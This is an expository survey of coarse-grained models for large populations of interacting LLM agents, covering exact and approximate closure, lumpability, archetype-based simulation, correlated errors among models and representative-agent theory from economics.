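# Coarse-grained models of large populations of interacting AI systems

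## What a coarse-grained model is and what it is for

A coarse-grained model describes a system of many parts with far fewer variables than the system has parts. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore where each molecule is. Epidemiologists forecast an outbreak from the number of people infected, without following individual patients. Populations of AI agents can be modeled in the same way. An agent, in this field, is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Many agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that produces a reply to whatever text it receives. People and companies now use such agents to shop, search, trade and post for them, and the agents increasingly interact with one another. Nobody can follow each agent when there are thousands or millions of them, and the questions that need answers are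 mostly about the whole population, such as whether a false story will spread, whether a market will settle, or whether half the agents will switch to a new habit at once.

### From many agents to a few numbers

A population has N agents, each with a state, such as an opinion, a bank balance or the contents of a memory file. The list of all N states is x, and the rule F turns the list at one time step into the list at the next. Together, x and F form a micro model, which tracks every agent separately. Micro models quickly become unmanageable as N grows. Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, count 2ᴺ configurations for agents that can hold only one of two opinions, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 agents.

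A projection, P, reduces the full list to one or a few macro variables, which are quantities computed from all or a large part of the population. Examples are the average opinion and the share of agents that hold a given opinion. Projection deliberately discards information, so many different lists can have the same average.

What the modeller then wants is a closure: a rule G that gives the next value of the macro variables from their present value alone. With a closure in hand she can put the micro model aside and run G. An exact closure exists if some G satisfies, for every full state x,

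P(F(x)) = G(P(x)).

On the left, every agent updates and the modeller then takes the average, while on the right she takes the average first and updates only that. If both orders always give the same answer, projection and dynamics commute, and the coarse model makes no error. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, apply this condition to cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch state by a fixed local rule. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, states it for societies of LLM agents. The condition requires that any two full states with the same macro values still have the same macro values one step later, so a single counterexample rules out an exact closure.

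When the micro model is random, the test applies to probabilities. Suppose the micro model is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. The macro variables also form a Markov chain from every starting point only if the micro chain is strongly lumpable, meaning that all full states with the same macro value have the same probability of moving to each of the other macro values. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out this theorem, which is due to Kemeny and Snell. When the condition holds, one can run the macro chain without running the micro one, as *Software in the natural world* (2024) points out.

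### A case that closes, and a change that breaks it

Let every agent move a fraction r of the way from its own opinion towards the population average m:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + r · (m(t) − xᵢ(t)).

Averaging this over all N agents gives m(t+1) = m(t), because the differences between m and the individual opinions sum to zero. So the average has an equation of its own, which is exact for any number of agents and any starting opinions, and the average never changes. Each agent's distance from the average is multiplied by 1 − r at each step, so the standard deviation is too. For example, four agents with opinions 0, 0, 4 and 8 have an average of 3. With r = 1/2, they move to 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5. The average is still 3, and every distance from it has halved.

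If one agent is stubborn and never moves, the new average depends on which opinion that agent holds. If the stubborn agent is the one at 8, the opinions become 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 8, with an average of 3.625. If it is one of the two at 0, they become 0, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, with an average of 2.625. Both populations started from an average of 3, so a rule that uses only the average cannot predict both results. In general, when agents move at different rates, the average changes by minus the covariance between rate and opinion, which cannot be calculated from the average alone.

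Tracking a second number fixes this. Let A be the average opinion of the agents that move and S the opinion of the stubborn one. Then A(t+1) = A(t) + r · (m(t) − A(t)), where m is the weighted mean of A and S, and S stays constant. With the stubborn agent at 8, A goes from 4/3 to 13/6, and three agents at 13/6 plus one at 8 average 3.625, which is correct. The model closes exactly with two variables, which it could not do with one, and it would also close for a million agents, provided that all agents in a group move at the same rate.

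Banisch and Lima found the same pattern in the voter model, in which a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. When every agent is equally likely to meet every other, the number b of agents with one of the opinions closes, because it rises or falls by one with probability b(N − b)/N² each. This implies, for example, that 100 agents who start evenly split need about 6,900 encounters on average to reach unanimity. But suppose there are only three agents, and agents 2 and 3 are not linked. When two agents agree and one dissents, the dissenter is twice as likely to convert if it is agent 1, who has two neighbours, as if it is either of the others, so b alone no longer determines the probabilities. Banisch and Lima restore closure by merging only those configurations that turn into one another when agents with identical connections are swapped, here agents 2 and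 3. This produces a longer list of macro states, and in an irregular network, where hardly any two agents have identical connections, the list may be nearly as long as the original.

What agents perceive matters as much as how they are connected. In one of Itkin's models, each agent keeps part of its old state, adds a response to the population average, and adds its own noise. The current average is enough to predict the expected next average exactly, however curved the response, because every agent responds to the same number. The actual average varies randomly around that prediction by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. The prediction is no longer exact if each agent misreads the average in its own way. Suppose the response is the square of the signal and the true average is 3. If half the agents read 2 and half read 4, the mean response is 10, but a model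 that uses the true average predicts 9. Adding more agents does not remove this difference, which is an example of an error floor.

The same applies to LLM agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies networks of 1,000 LLM agents that decide whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Their decisions depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction who had shared. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared with a probability of at most 0.01, while an agent with 20 out of 100 shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Predictions from the fraction alone, which many older models of contagion use, were therefore wrong, and more so on networks where some agents have many more contacts than others. A reduced model that used the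 measured response for each number of contacts came close to the spread in the full LLM simulations, including the share of initial sharers at which a post takes off. The agents had no memory and all ran on one small model, so a population with longer histories might well need further variables.

### Inexact closure, and exact closure that is no use

Most real populations will not meet the exact condition, so a modeller has to ask how much error this causes. Itkin calls the one-step mismatch between the two sides the commutation defect. How much it builds up depends on whether the coarse rule shrinks or stretches small differences. If the rule halves them at each step, the accumulated error never exceeds twice the one-step defect. If it leaves them unchanged, the error can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If it stretches them by a tenth at each step, the error after fifty steps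 can be more than a thousand times the defect. A rough closure can therefore be good enough for a population that tends to settle down, but near a tipping point even a good closure may be reliable only for a short time.

A coarse-grained model can satisfy the condition perfectly and still teach us almost nothing, so closure matters only for a macro variable that someone has a reason to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest cellular automata and succeeded with 240. Some of the successes are striking. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but if one groups its cells in threes and records only whether all three are switched on, the record exactly follows a much simpler rule. Rule 110, which is complex enough to carry out any computation, also has an exact reduction, to a rule under which everything goes blank after one step. But that reduction tracks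 a pattern of five cells that rule 110 never produces, so we learn nothing from it about what rule 110 computes. The number of agents in a closed population also follows an exact law, because it stays constant.

### Two routes

A modeller can coarse-grain a population in two ways. One is to treat a whole sub-population as one agent. The other is to leave individual agents out of the description and write a law for a property of the population as a whole.

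When a model treats a group as one agent, the group still observes, prefers and responds. The model can therefore address questions about incentives and strategy, such as how a company's fleet of a million purchasing agents will react to a higher price, or what happens when three such fleets compete. Economists have long done this with a representative agent, a single imagined agent whose choices stand for a group's total or average. Builders of LLM simulations do something similar to save money. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a method by Chopra and colleagues that queries the LLM for representative groups and then draws individual actions from each group's distribution of answers. In *APS*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) query a selection of typical agents, apply their answers to similar ones, and spot-check a sample of the rest.

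A bolder version treats the group as a collective agent with a goal of its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard illustration, a termite colony. Saying that the colony has the goal of building a mound predicts its behaviour very well, but saying the same of a single termite explains little.

A law for a collective property suits other questions, such as how fast something spreads, where the tipping point lies, whether fluctuations die out, and how the answer changes as the population grows. It does not require the agents to share a purpose or form tidy groups, but it does not show which agents do what. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) gave LLM agents a repeated cooperation game that human volunteers had played on a network, and found that the agents matched the humans in overall cooperation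 but not in individual behaviour. That may be enough for someone who cares only about the level of cooperation, but not for someone who wants to know which participants to approach or what a change to a few of them would do.

A single model often combines the routes. The repaired example with the stubborn agent treats the movers as a unit and then gives the two group values a joint law.

### Why AI populations call for such models

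Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace. Software agents are easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Their example of speed is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances faster than people could react, although later studies found that they did not cause it.

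Tests of single agents do not reveal such effects. An agent can work as intended locally and still contribute to a large harm, and agents that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops, cycles or sudden shifts that none would show alone. In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, an LLM repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that a reader model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though each rewrite was ordinary editing by itself. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in games where private gain conflicts with the common good, large groups tend to end up with poor results for everyone when agents imitate whoever does best.

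The alternative to a coarse-grained model is to simulate the whole population, as some researchers do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists AgentSociety, a simulated city with over 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a simulated social network that supports up to a million. OASIS reaches that size partly because some actions don't involve an LLM call and not all agents are active at once. The computation needed for a full simulation grows with the number of agents times the number of rounds. Itkin estimates that a single run with a thousand agents takes tens of dollars and tens of hours, which is manageable once but burdensome when one wants to vary ten assumptions. A full simulation of 10 million agents over eight rounds takes 80 million LLM calls, while Zheng and colleagues needed only about 210,000 with their typical agents.

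In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems), Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA (a British government research agency) opened a $10 million fund for multi-agent safety research, with grants of up to $1 million (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*). Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that most safety evaluations look at models in isolation and that tools to predict and measure sudden collective changes do not yet exist. One of the fund's four areas is close to a specification for coarse-grained models (Cooperative AI Foundation, *The Science of Agent Networks*). In this area, the fund seeks models that predict how collective capabilities and volatility vary with a population's size, the variety of its members and the pattern of their connections. It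 also seeks workable definitions of a collective agent, on the grounds that several existing ones need infeasibly many observations or rest on abstractions that are hard to apply.

The full agenda for the same programme, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, calls for test environments that reproduce the behaviour of the most advanced agents "rather than coarse abstractions". That seems right, and it is compatible with the rest of the programme. We trust a coarse model when it agrees with a more detailed one, but this agreement proves little if the detailed simulation is itself oversimplified.

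To build or judge a coarse-grained model, a modeller first decides what to predict and which agents to group together. If she treats a group as one unit, she then needs to find a representative agent for it or test whether the group behaves like an agent with a goal. If she wants a collective law, she tries to derive it from how the agents behave, whether they imitate one another or optimise given what the rest of the population does. She often does this in the mean-field limit, where each agent responds to the population as a whole rather than to particular agents. If she can't derive a law, she can fit a substitute that takes little compute to run to the agents' recorded decisions. She also needs ways to measure properties that only the population has. These models can be applied to decentralised systems and to economies of AI agents, but a model should pass certain checks before anyone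 relies on it.

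## Choosing what to predict and which agents to group

A coarse-grained model can work well for one question and be useless for another, so the modeller should write down the question before grouping any agents. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) studies how stimulus payments affected New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, using 8.4 million simulated residents whose decisions are supplied by an LLM. This question determines the quantities to predict (infections and unemployment), the time span (months) and the intervention (a payment). The model therefore needs a variable through which money can change what people do.

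The quantity and time span a modeler chooses to predict limit which agents she can merge. Agents can share a group if the differences between them don't affect that quantity. Over a longer time span, small differences within a group have more chance to build up. A quantity that accounting rules fix regardless of what the agents do is a poor choice, because every model predicts it correctly.

Predicting the effects of interventions is the most demanding task. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recall the Lucas critique in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*. This is an objection from economics that past data alone cannot predict the effect of a new policy, because people adapt to it. Two agents that have behaved identically for a year may still react differently to a payment, and if they do, a model of the payment's effect has to put them in separate groups.

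### When merging loses nothing

Some groupings of states lose no accuracy, and Kemeny and Snell's lumpability condition is the test for them. For any two groups G and H, every state in G must have the same total probability of moving into H. KhudaBukhsh, Auddy and colleagues (2018) call this Dynkin's criterion in *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries*.

Suppose an AI worker is idle, writing or coding, and changes state once an hour with these probabilities:

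| From | To idle | To writing | To coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Writing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coding | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

We can merge writing and coding into a single "busy" state because a writing agent and a coding agent both go idle with probability 0.2. Their two rows differ in how agents move between writing and coding, but this doesn't affect the merged chain. In that chain, an idle agent becomes busy with probability 0.4 and a busy one goes idle with probability 0.2, so in the long run a third of the agents are idle.

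Suppose we change the two busy rows so that a writing agent goes idle with probability 0.6 and otherwise keeps writing, while a coding agent goes idle with probability 0.2 and otherwise keeps coding. The chain now fails the test because the grouped process has memory, meaning that the probability of a busy agent going idle depends on how long it has been busy. An agent that has just become busy is equally likely to be writing or coding, so it goes idle in the next hour with probability 0.40. If it is still busy after that hour, it is more likely to be coding, and the probability drops to 0.33, then to 0.28, and eventually towards 0.20.

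How much this matters depends on the question. In the long run, 3/7 of the agents (about 43%) are idle, and a two-state model reproduces this share if busy agents go idle with probability 0.3, the long-run average. The model is less accurate over shorter periods. If the operator restarts every agent in the idle state, 52% are idle after two hours, but the model predicts 48%. It also can't represent some interventions, such as making coding agents finish twice as fast, because it has no separate coding state. That change raises the true long-run idle share to 55%, whereas doubling the model's probability that a busy agent goes idle would give 60%.

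KhudaBukhsh and colleagues point out that two useless groupings always pass the test: putting all configurations of the population into one group, which leaves nothing to predict, and giving each configuration its own group, which makes the model no smaller. The usual compromise is to count how many agents are in each state. For 100 agents with three possible states, this reduces about 5 × 10⁴⁷ configurations to 5,151. Counting is exact when the agents are interchangeable, so the modeller has to decide which agents to treat as interchangeable.

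### Four ways to sort the agents

A modeler might group agents by base model (the LLM an agent runs on), role, owner, observed behavior, or position in the network. These criteria can produce very different groups.

How much an agent's base model matters seems to depend on the outcome measured. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 simulations of a small social network whose agents ran on different LLMs. Each agent also had a persona, a character description taken from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They rotated which LLM played which persona to separate the effects of each on how many comments an agent's posts received. With two LLMs, the base model explained 10.2% of the variance in comments per post and the persona 8.6%. With four, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%, and the persona had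 no predictive value on held-out data. *Stable Personas* (2026) instead measured how strongly LLMs expressed an assigned persona, and found that the persona accounted for about 90% of the variance and the base model for less than 3%.

I see no real conflict between these two results, since they concern different quantities. Grouping by base model suits forecasts of which agents will get attention, while grouping by persona suits forecasts of how agents will present themselves. Roytburg and Ippolito found that when three LLMs shared the network, agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 48% more comments from other agents than they would under random mixing. With four LLMs, they received 93% more. A group's behaviour in one mixture of LLMs may therefore not carry over to another, so a model meant to predict the effect of adding a new LLM needs to include the mixture as a variable.

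Grouping agents by owner seems natural, because one owner can change the instructions of all its agents at once. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied 173,473 agents registered under ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents that runs on several blockchains. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain, so grouping by wallet on BNB Smart Chain leaves a very large number of groups. However, two text templates covered 85.2% of the agents on that chain that had a usable description. If agents with the same template also behave alike, a modeller could cover most of the chain's agents with two groups.

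Registration data can mislead in the other direction too. One account on the Base blockchain received 6,975 agent identities but passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, so it was distributing identities rather than running all the agents. Only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the chain, had a valid file that listed at least one service, so most weren't working agents. A modeller who takes N from such a registry should first remove these placeholders.

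When she knows neither the base model nor the owner, she can cluster agents by their behaviour. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) did this for 154 LLM agents that competed for a limited resource, using six measures such as how often an agent made requests and how long it went without supply. It found three types, which it labels opportunistic (48%), aggressive (27%) and conservative (25%). The clusters were moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.458 (1 means perfectly distinct). Some of the differences between types may come from the varying length of the experiments, since an agent in a longer experiment has more time to suffer a long shortage. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) clusters LLMs so that a large set of similar ones does not dominate a pooled forecast, but it explicitly does not treat the clusters as intrinsic types. The same caution is sensible for interventions,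 because agents that act alike under today's incentives may do so for different reasons.

Position in the network matters when agents respond mainly to their contacts. Grouping agents that can be swapped without changing the network is exact, as Banisch and Lima showed for the voter model, but KhudaBukhsh and colleagues note that large random networks usually have few such symmetries and that finding them all takes a great deal of computation. They therefore relax the requirement, grouping agents whose surroundings in the network look the same out to k steps. The grouped process is then only approximately Markov, but they prove that their measure of the error falls as k increases. Increasing k also creates more groups, which makes the model larger.

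### One set of queries for each type of agent

AgentTorch, the software behind the New York simulation, groups agents by the information in their prompts. Each prompt gives a resident's age, gender, region and income, the number of new cases nearby and how that number has changed, the months since the pandemic began, and any stimulus payment. It then has two questions, whether the resident will isolate at home and whether they will work. Residents whose prompts contain the same information form an archetype. Ages and incomes come in bands, so there are far fewer archetypes than residents.

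For each archetype and each decision, the program queries the LLM M times and takes the share of "yes" answers as a probability. Each resident of that archetype then draws their own decision from that probability, so members of an archetype don't all do the same thing. Residents can move to another archetype as their circumstances change. With K archetypes and A decisions, a step needs K × A × M queries, however many residents there are. Chopra and colleagues needed 400 queries to GPT-3.5 to give each of the 8.4 million residents one weekly decision. Chopra puts the cost of a 90-step run at $500.

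To test accuracy, Chopra and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to New York data and compared their forecasts, over 16 weeks for infections and 80 weeks for unemployment. The two versions with an LLM had the same budget of 300 queries per step. The figures are mean squared errors:

| Version | Unemployment | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypes, 8.4 million agents | 24.6 | 95 |
| Hand-written rules, 8.4 million agents | 41.1 | 2,915 |
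| One query per agent, 300 agents | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Archetypes did clearly better, but the last row differs from the first in two ways: its agents were each queried separately, and there were only 300 of them, whose results the authors scaled up to the city. The test therefore shows how best to use 300 queries, not how close archetypes come to a full population of separately queried agents, which would be infeasible to run. Results were more modest in a separate check against official employment data, where the simulated willingness to work moved with actual labour-force participation in three of the five boroughs.

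The method assumes that residents with the same prompt entries have the same probability of each decision, which is a practical form of the lumpability condition. It can also only model interventions that change something in the prompt. Chopra and colleagues included the pandemic's duration in the prompt, so they could test the effect of people being more tired of it. Adding 30 weeks made the simulated residents less willing to isolate and the outbreak worse. To test a change in what friends recommend, they would have had to add friends to the prompt.

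Using one estimate for every resident of an archetype also limits statistical precision. If the true probability of a "yes" is one half and the program estimates it from three queries, the standard error is 0.29, and every resident of that archetype shares the same error. With 100 archetypes of equal size, the errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the citywide share is about 0.029. A sample of 300 independent agents would give the same precision, although the simulation contains 8.4 million. Adding archetypes or queries reduces this error, but adding residents does not. Neither more archetypes nor more queries would remove a bias that the LLM shows in every query.

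Itkin tested the shortcut with decisions from another LLM, DeepSeek, and found that it works for the isolation decisions in the New York model but not for infection. People decide whether to isolate in response to a signal that everyone shares, and the error in this part of the model shrank as the number of archetypes grew. Infection, however, passes between particular contacts. When Itkin replaced the contact network with a population that mixes evenly, the model predicted too high a peak, mainly because real contacts cluster. If my contacts also know one another, many of the people I could infect have already caught the disease from someone else. AgentTorch avoids this problem by using archetypes only for decisions and simulating infection person by person on a contact network. The same split would suit AI agents that read a common price feed but pass messages, or malicious instructions,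 to particular partners.

### Why a million copies do not average out

Large populations are supposed to be easier to predict because individual quirks cancel. This is true of independent agents, but copies of one LLM share their quirks. Let each agent's deviation from its expected behaviour have variance s², and let any two agents' deviations have correlation r. The variance of the sum is then N variances of s² plus N(N − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

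s² [(1 − r)/N + r].

The first term vanishes as N grows and the second stays. We can express this as an effective number of independent agents, the number that would give the same variance:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

However large N becomes, the effective number of independent agents never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.05, a hundred agents count as about 17 independent ones and a million count as about 20. Even with this weak correlation, the standard deviation of the mean never falls below 22% of a single agent's.

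Measured correlations between LLMs are far higher than 0.05. Most of the data come from panels of LLMs that judge texts or answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The nine LLMs' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges on other tasks, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of between 1.4 and 2 independent judges.

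LLM forecasts have the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three LLMs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The problem may grow as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs and found that two models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or an architecture, and when both were more accurate.

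Populations usually contain several model families of unequal size. Suppose three families have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, with perfect correlation within each family and none between them. The variance of the mean is the variance of a single agent, s², times the sum of the squared shares, 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This is the same variance as the mean of 1/0.38, or about 2.6, independent agents.

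Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index, a measure of how concentrated an industry is. It is central to the granular hypothesis in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011). Gabaix showed that the ups and downs of single firms do not cancel across an economy if a few firms are enormous, although economists had argued that they would cancel among millions of firms. He estimated that the 100 largest US firms explain about a third of the variation in output growth. *Economic Networks* (2022) works through a stylised version with a realistic distribution of firm sizes, in which shocks to single firms account for almost 90% of aggregate volatility. In an AI population, a family of small agents that share a model can have the same effect as a giant firm, even if no single agent is large.

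In practice, correlation is imperfect within families and above zero between them. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. If we apply these figures to a large population with the 50/30/20 split, the variance of the mean is s² × (0.53 × 0.38 + 0.34 × 0.62), or 0.41s², and the effective number is 2.4. Ten families of equal size would raise it only to 2.8. Spreading agents across more vendors has a limited effect because most of the remaining correlation is between families.

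This is a good reason to make each family a group. The error its members share then becomes a variable that the modeller can measure and track. If an update shifts the largest family's behaviour by one unit, for example, she knows the population average will move by half a unit before any agents react.

The effective number depends on what she wants to predict. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 LLMs matched 2.3 to 3.8 people in how accurately it reproduced the spread of human answers, but 4.2 to 6.5 people in the variety of its errors. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked independently. For predicting how many applicants get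 no interview, the 20 firms were equivalent to five or six independent firms.

Even a correctly measured r can lead a modeller to underestimate the chance of rare events in which all agents fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 LLMs a set of competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model with the same average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the observed figure rests on only 17 problems. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails at once, so a modeller who cares about simultaneous failure has to count it directly.

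## Replacing a sub-population with one representative agent

A modeller who has chosen a group of agents may want to replace it with a single agent. Suppose 100 purchasing agents each want one unit of some good. Half of them accept any price up to 10, and half accept any price up to 2. If the modeller replaces them with one agent that has the average limit, 6, and multiplies its decision by 100, the model predicts that all 100 agents buy at a price of 5 and that none buy at 8. In fact, 50 buy at each of these prices. No other limit would fix this, because a single agent that either buys or doesn't can only give totals of 0 or 100.

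A different representative agent matches the fleet's total demand at every price. It is a single buyer that can use 100 units and values the first 50 at 10 each and the other 50 at 2 each. This buyer resembles no member of the fleet, but a representative agent only has to reproduce the group's total.

Whether a representative agent exists depends largely on how money affects choices. Suppose each of 100 agents will pay up to a tenth of its budget, and half have budgets of 100 and half have 20. At a price of either 5 or 8, only the 50 richer agents buy. If the operator moves 40 from each richer agent to a poorer one, every agent has 60 and will pay up to 6, so all 100 buy at 5 and none buy at 8. The transfer changes demand but not the total budget or the agents' rule, so no single agent that responds only to the price and the total budget can match demand both before and after it.

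### When the distribution of money doesn't matter

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand is unaffected by such transfers. His condition concerns indirect utility, which is the highest utility an agent can reach at prices p with a budget m. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, states it as

vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p) · mᵢ.

The term aᵢ can differ from agent to agent, but b must be the same for all of them. An extra unit of money therefore adds the same utility whoever receives it. A standard result called Roy's identity turns this into purchases: demand for a good is minus the effect of its price on indirect utility, divided by the effect of money. If aᵢ′ and b′ are the derivatives with respect to that price, agent i buys

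xᵢ = −(aᵢ′ + b′ · mᵢ) / b.

Adding this up over all agents gives

X = −(Σaᵢ′ + b′ · M) / b,

where M is the total budget. The individual budgets have dropped out. Each agent's demand is a straight line in its own budget, and all the lines have the same slope.

Suppose that at current prices one agent buys 4 units of a good plus 0.02 for each unit of its budget, and another buys 1 plus 0.02 for each unit of its budget. With budgets of 100 and 50, they buy 6 and 2, or 8 in total. If 30 of the first agent's budget moves to the second, they buy 5.4 and 2.6, which is still 8. But if the second agent buys 0.05 for each unit of its budget instead of 0.02, the same transfer raises the total from 9.5 to 10.4.

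Under Gorman's condition, total demand is also the demand of a single agent with indirect utility Σaᵢ(p) + b(p) · M. That agent's utility equals the sum of the members' utilities however they divide the money, so it can represent them in welfare judgements as well as forecasts.

The condition is so restrictive that essentially only two kinds of population meet it, according to *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018). In the first, preferences are quasi-linear, meaning that spare money has a constant value and a richer agent buys no more of the good than a poorer one. The 100-unit buyer works under this assumption. In the second, all agents have the same homothetic preferences, meaning that they divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions whatever the size of the budget. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) considers such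 populations extremely implausible among people, but a fleet of software agents all instructed to spend 30% of their budgets on computing would qualify.

### Letting the representative change with the distribution

Gorman required a single representative that works for every division of income among the agents. Recomputing the representative whenever the division changes lets a modeller cover many more populations. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) shows how to do this for agents with homothetic preferences, which no longer need to be identical. Each agent has an expenditure function, which gives the cost of reaching one unit of utility at given prices. The modeller averages the logarithms of these functions, weighting each agent by its share of total income. The result is the log expenditure function of a single agent whose demand matches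 the group's at all prices.

For example, fleet A spends 80% of its money on computing and 20% on data, and fleet B does the reverse. If A has 300 and B has 100, computing receives 260 of the 400, so the representative spends 65% on it. If 100 then moves from A to B, the representative should spend 50% on computing instead. The modeller therefore needs A's share of the money as a second macro variable, as in the case of the population with one stubborn agent. The recipe also requires incomes that don't depend on prices, so it suits agents that spend an allowance from their owners better than agents that earn their money by trading.

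Oyama proves that a group's demand is also that of a single agent if the division of money maximises one fixed measure of the group's welfare at all prices and total budgets. Economists often have a family in mind, but a company that reassigned its agents' budgets after every price change, always to serve the same objective, would have the same effect. Its fleet would be close to a group with a goal of its own. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) shows that a representative exists quite generally if the analyst lets the distribution of income adjust. Finding a representative that fits past data is therefore not very informative unless the modeller also specifies how income was distributed and whether that will continue.

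### What rational agents do not guarantee

Replacing agents with one representative is harder to justify when they earn their money by selling what they own, because every price change then also redistributes wealth. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved results about this case that economists sum up as "anything goes". *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) reviews them.

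The setting is an exchange economy. Each of finitely many agents starts with a bundle of goods and trades at given prices. Its preferences are of the textbook kind: they are complete and continuous, more is better, and a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either. An agent's excess demand for a good is the amount it wants minus the amount it already has. Three properties carry over from single agents to the total:

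- Excess demand changes continuously with prices.
- Its total value at those prices is zero, because every agent spends exactly what it earns (Walras' law).
- Only relative prices matter.

Debreu proved that no other property carries over in general. For any function of prices with these three properties, and any positive minimum price, there is a population with no more agents than goods whose total excess demand equals that function wherever all prices are above the minimum.

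The weak axiom of revealed preference is one of the properties lost. An agent that satisfies it and chooses x when y is available will not choose y when x is available. A group can violate the axiom even if all its members obey it, and then no standard representative agent can reproduce the group's choices. The group may also have several equilibria (prices at which demand equals supply).

This can happen with only two agents. In an example of Toda and Walsh's, both start with the same amount of two goods. One cares mostly about the first good and the other mostly about the second, with mirror-image weights, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before by a constant amount. If the weights are 10% and 90%, and p is the price of the second good relative to the first, setting demand equal to supply gives

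(p − 1)(9p² − 32p + 9) = 0.

The market therefore clears at a relative price of 0.31, 1 or 3.25. A standard representative agent would give only one price, so the modeller would miss two of the possible outcomes. If utility is logarithmic instead of quadratic, the market clears only at a price of 1.

Aggregation may still be possible under assumptions the theorems don't cover. Toda and Walsh point out that these include numerical bounds on utility, restrictions on who owns what, and limits on the number of goods or agents. One such bound concerns relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra units lose value as an agent acquires more. If utility is a sum of separate terms for each good and relative risk aversion never exceeds one, there is only one equilibrium. When all agents start with the same bundle scaled up or down, the bound can be raised to four. A modeller therefore needs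 to know something specific about her agents, because she can infer very little from their rationality alone.

### Kirman's critique

Macroeconomists nonetheless kept describing whole economies as one rational consumer. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that they did so because they wanted a unique and stable equilibrium and, given the theorems, could not derive one from the behaviour of many individuals. They obtained it by assuming a single individual. He concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial".

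Similarity among agents does not, in general, justify replacing them with one representative agent. Kirman and Koch proved that the anything-goes result holds even if all agents have identical preferences and almost identical incomes. So in a population built from one LLM and one prompt, differences in what the copies own could be enough to prevent them from acting as one textbook consumer, even if their preferences were exactly the same.

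Kirman also objects that a representative that fits agents' choices today may not fit after a policy change that affects only some of them. He cites a model of margin requirements, which set how much of their own money investors must put into a purchase. A new requirement constrained only some investors, so the representative that matched the market beforehand no longer matched it afterwards. In the purchasing fleet, a rule that forbids agents to pay more than 6 has no effect on a representative with a limit of 6, but it cuts actual sales at a price of 8 from 50 to zero.

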